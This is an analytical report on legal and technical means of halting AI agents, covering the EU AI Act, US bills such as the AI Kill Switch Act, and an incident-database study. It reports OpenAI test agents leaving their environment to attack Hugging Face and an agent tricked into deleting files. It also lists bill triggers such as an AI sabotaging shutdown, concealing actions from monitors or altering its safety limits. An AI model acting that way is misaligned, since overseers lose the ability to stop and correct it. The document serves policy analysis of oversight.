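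If a model has been openly released, the retailer can still shut down its own copy, and a cloud provider can shut down copies on its machines, but neither can stop copies running elsewhere. Helen Toner, the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that there will be no single kill switch because some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction. Being able to run a model without its developer can also be useful. During the July attack, responders turned to an open model after commercial ones refused to help.

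Control over the chips could reach further. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. This resembles a lease enforced by the hardware. If the licence expired, the chip would stop running any model, including a downloaded one. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Chips without the feature would be unaffected. Whoever issued the licences could also cut off a company or country for reasons unrelated to safety.

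### Arrangements that depend on others joining

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue that agents need shared external systems, much as websites do for secure connections. These systems would link actions to agents and their owners, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and remedy harm. They would include commitment devices, which make agents' promises enforceable. For example, a program could hold the retailer's $9,000 until the supplier delivered fans with a valid safety certificate. Both companies would have to accept the program, and someone trustworthy would have to confirm the certificate.

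If each agent carried a credential naming its owner, other organisations could check it before dealing with the agent, and it would help them find out whom to call. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues such credentials. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. The first companies to demand credentials would therefore lose business. If 30 percent of customers' agents have credentials, a shop that insists on them turns away the other 70 percent.

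Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central service, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept it. Short expiry times help, but they are awkward for agents that run for months. A central service would solve this, but it would gain a great deal of power, since it could exclude a business from every site that required its credentials. The retailer would want to know why a credential was withdrawn and be able to appeal to someone independent.

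Contracts can create stop rights without new technology. The retailer and the fan supplier could agree that either may pause the other's orders for two hours if they exceed $50,000 in a day, and that each must name a person who answers at any time. The contract should also settle what evidence justifies a longer pause and who pays if the alarm was false. It binds only the companies that sign it, so it can't help against anyone else's agent. A powerful customer may impose one-sided terms, or a company may use a pause to avoid a purchase it regrets. A short time limit and compensation for groundless pauses would discourage such misuse of pauses.

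A common channel for reporting incidents would let companies compare what they have seen. In July, Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials that OpenAI later found among its own agents' files. If both companies had reported promptly to the same channel, someone might have made the connection sooner. The companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the least reason to report them, so Reid and colleagues suggest making reporting mandatory under shared agreements.

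A central channel also has weaknesses. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes doubts about a US clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the government scaled back in August. Commentators questioned whether it could handle the volume of reports that AI produces, and warned that storing so many undisclosed flaws in one place could make it a target. A channel for agent incidents would face the same problems. It would also need to check reports before anyone acted on them, or a competitor could get the retailer's agents blocked by filing a false report.

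A platform can limit all the agents on it without waiting for their owners to agree. A marketplace, for example, can cap each agent's orders, delay price changes or pause trading, as the circuit breakers proposed for agent markets would. Owners can evade a per-agent limit by registering more agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. At that average of about 88 agents per person, a limit of ten orders per agent would allow each owner about 880. The limit therefore has to apply to the owner, which again requires reliable identities. A marketplace that also sells its own goods could set limits that hurt its competitors, so someone independent should be able to review them.

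No marketplace can pause agents on another. If agents on five marketplaces react to one another's prices and one marketplace halts trading, the other four keep running, and agents from the halted marketplace may move to them and add to the problem. Reid and colleagues find that the components of a joint halt are well understood but that no standards body has brought the operators together to build one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a joint halt and interrupted businesses that had done nothing wrong.

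## What does the law require, and who may order a shutdown?

A law can require a company to be able to stop its AI agents, require it to stop them in certain circumstances, or let someone outside the company order a halt. Each of these may achieve little without the others. For example, a company may be able to stop its agents but have no legal duty to do so, and an official may have the power to order a halt that nobody is technically able to carry out.

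In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding rules on stopping in only seven. Of those, only the laws of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a user's right to use the system. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI's policies commit them to delaying or withholding development or release under some conditions, but none provides for halting a model already in use.

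### Article 14 and the stop that ends in a safe state

The EU's AI Act addresses stopping AI systems mainly in Article 14, which covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certained regulated products. Ordering fans is not one of the high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the retailer's 500 purchasing agents even if it ran them in the EU. It would apply if the retailer used a similar group to screen job applicants.

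The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

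The provider must enable these only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 also doesn't specify when an overseer must use the stop. Article 26 does require the deployer, the organisation using the system, to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find such risks.

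National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling it. No outside authority can operate the stop button itself. If a system breaks the Act's rules, the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. A group of agents as active as the retailer's would take about 15 million actions in those three weeks. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

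The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. Rail regulators learned how much such a definition can matter from the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope, held by too few hand brakes and by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters responding to a small fire shut that locomotive down, following railway instructions. The air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Canadian and US regulators then issued detailed rules on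 how to secure a stopped train. Nobody has yet written comparable rules for a halted AI agent that has sent a payment but not recorded it.

### Why Article 14 suits a single system better than a group

Suppose the retailer buys a recruitment system in which an orchestrator starts sub-agents to read applications, check references and arrange interviews. The provider must describe the oversight measures in technical documents before it sells the system. But the orchestrator sets the number of sub-agents and their tasks only when applications arrive. A stop button that the provider tested with five sub-agents may not stop all fifty that are running on a busy day.

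The Act also doesn't settle whether each sub-agent is a separate system or part of a larger one. If the orchestrator and its sub-agents are one system, stopping only the orchestrator wouldn't satisfy Article 14, because the whole system would not have come to a halt. Treating them as one system seems the better reading, since the article would otherwise offer little protection against orphaned sub-agents. That reading is harder to apply when a sub-agent, such as a reference-checking service, belongs to another company.

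Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent's software, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places, and no law in his survey covers the agent's server, the processors or the power supply. The EU rules specify whom each company must inform but not in what order the companies should act, and nobody has to confirm that the whole system has stopped.

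Responsibility can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. If the retailer substantially modifies the recruitment system or sells it under its own name, it takes on the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the model, but it owes the retailer only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Under the Act, these are mainly meant to help show that the system complies with the rules, not to stop it. The retailer should therefore make sure its contract with the developer includes the right to have the system stopped.

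Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has officially recognised, is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. They missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. To be useful for groups of agents, the standard would have to specify that a stop covers sub-agents started after the provider tested the system.

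South Korea and Vietnam give officials more direct powers. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order the shutdown of a system that has no such function. In Vietnam, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require them to suspend it.

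### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system, according to Perez's survey, which he revised in October 2026. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on export controls. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and doesn't mention halting a system.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering advanced AI to others as a service, if the computing power used to develop that AI has a market price of more than $100 million. It wouldn't cover the retailer, but it might cover the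 company that supplies the retailer's model.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, could order any of these measures after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

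- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend
- it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by changing its safety restrictions without permission

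The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company with the minimum revenue would owe a year's AI income after 25 days.

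The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents left their isolated environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still under way. Limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment would remove the doubt.

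The House referred the bill to a subcommittee, and it had not become law by early October. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

### Other American proposals and voluntary standards

The Stop Rogue AI Act targets organisations with agents on their networks, not the largest developers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 9 September. Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents.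 The office's description doesn't mention any power for officials to order a shutdown.

This bill could do more for a company like the retailer than the AI Kill Switch Act could, because an accurate list and revocable access would help it stop its own agents. But the retailer could ignore the standards unless it sold to the government or its customers insisted on them.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. A later law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez notes that the law doesn't specify what officials should do with a report.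 Jefferson Public Radio reports that a California panel proposed government orders to stop dangerous models in November 2026.

Singapore has no binding AI statute. IMDA's guide to agentic AI advises organisations to prepare ways of taking a malfunctioning agent offline and to decide which steps need a person's approval. NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, also voluntary, recommends that organisations have mechanisms for disengaging or deactivating AI systems. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and identity. Companies can adopt such guidance faster than a legislature can pass a law, but nobody can force them to follow it.

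The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Who must be able to stop | Who must stop, and when | Who outside may order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers, if they have reason to consider that there is a risk | National authorities and the Commission, through recall or withdrawal |
| South Korea's informatisation law | Nobody, though a minister may recommend it | Whoever receives an agency's request, unless there is good cause to refuse | Any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
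| Vietnam's AI law | Nobody explicitly | Developers and providers may have to suspend or recall after a serious incident | State agencies, after a serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The largest AI companies | Those companies, when ordered | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Federal agencies and contractors, under NIST's standards | No duty described | No power described |
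| Singapore and NIST guidance | Nobody, though both recommend it | Nobody | Nobody |

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

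In 972 of these cases, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Perez classified 506 of these gaps as legal or institutional and 126 as technical.

Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cut-off inside the system accounted for the other 32.

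The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision. In 30 of the 35 agentic cases where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technical. These figures give some support to requiring companies to build a way to stop such systems, because a legal power to order a halt would not have been enough. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about groups of language-model agents.

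### How reliable are the figures?

The database over-represents failures, because nobody is likely to report an incident if the retailer stops a worker before it places a bad order. The 80 percent figure therefore describes reported harms, and would probably be lower if it covered every time an AI system began to go wrong. The median incident also dates from 2024, before companies widely used groups of agents.

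Deciding what counts as a stop can also be hard. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the death in Tempe. He doesn't count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child, because he excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete. The two cases look similar enough that another researcher might have classified them the same way.

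The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases. Most cases had the same answer, "no stop", so much of that agreement could be expected by chance. The study's kappa score, which corrects for this, was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That score implies that two coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 63 percent of the time. On whether a stop would have been feasible, the models agreed in only 60 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.32.

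Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since language models can make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 cases that the models had agreed on and changed five of them. He chose difficult cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower than one in five.

The finding that most gaps were legal is the least secure. Perez has no measure of agreement for this distinction, and he decided in advance to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. He reasoned that these cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. But he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, which could equally make the gap technical. Of the 506 legal gaps, 236 involved harms from information, and reclassifying 191 of the 506 would reverse the result.

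The finding that most reported systems kept running is more robust. Apart from the rule on platform content, Perez decided close cases against his own argument. Deciding them the other way would raise the share that kept running to about 86 percent. He also published his categories and procedure, so others can check his work.

### Should the law require a way to shut AI down?

A company that builds a shutdown control pays for it, but many of those the control protects are outside the company, as Hugging Face was in July. Companies may therefore invest too little in such controls, and they can't easily add them during an emergency, as OpenAI's nine-day search for the last known copy of its models showed. One supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, quoted by Ted Lieu's office, argues that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. Another predicts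 that developers with such controls will win customers, but if that were certain, developers wouldn't need a law to make them build the controls.

Semafor warns that a shutdown may fail because a capable model might copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch. Perez replies that people can halt the software around a model whatever the model produces, so the law should require controls at several of the places where someone can halt the agent, and the agent should be unable to change those controls. This is a good answer for agents on computers that the company controls, but it doesn't help with copies running elsewhere. The law can require companies to test their controls and fix the failures they find, though this can't guarantee that a shutdown will work.

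A shutdown mechanism is also a target for attackers, since anyone who gains control of it could halt thousands of businesses at once. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Companies can reduce this danger by verifying every order and requiring two people to approve those with the widest effect. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company, so attackers would have no government-held switch to steal. But they could still forge an order, and the bill has no specific requirements for authenticating orders or securing the controls.

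Critics also worry that officials could abuse the power by punishing a company or favouring its competitors. The June directive shows why, since the government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. The AI Kill Switch Act would make officials more accountable by requiring the secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, keep the measure proportionate and report to Congress. A company could also ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days.

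These safeguards have gaps. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, that counts as a refusal. The triggers are also broad, because only one of the four kinds of incident requires serious harm. Read literally, the definition of escaping control could cover a purchasing agent that raises its own spending limit from $10,000 to $12,000. Proportionality should prevent a full shutdown in that case, but requiring a minimum level of danger would set a clearer limit.

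Court review may not be enough either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court found that this did not violate the first court's order. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

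The concern about state power applies mainly to shutdown orders from outside the company. Requiring a company to be able to stop its own agents gives officials much less control over it, so a legislature could adopt that requirement first. The legislature could then limit emergency orders to serious and imminent danger, make them expire after a few days unless a judge extends them, and require officials to publish their reasons when that is safe.

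In *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), TechRepublic raises the concern that even a justified order can disrupt customers who have done nothing wrong. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving work to an earlier version. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat the infrastructure provision and requires only that the measure fit the nature and immediacy of the incident.

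The bill also doesn't specify when a company may restart its system. Aviation offers a better model. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. An AI shutdown order could similarly list what the company must fix and who will check it, so that customers would know what has to happen before their agents can run again.
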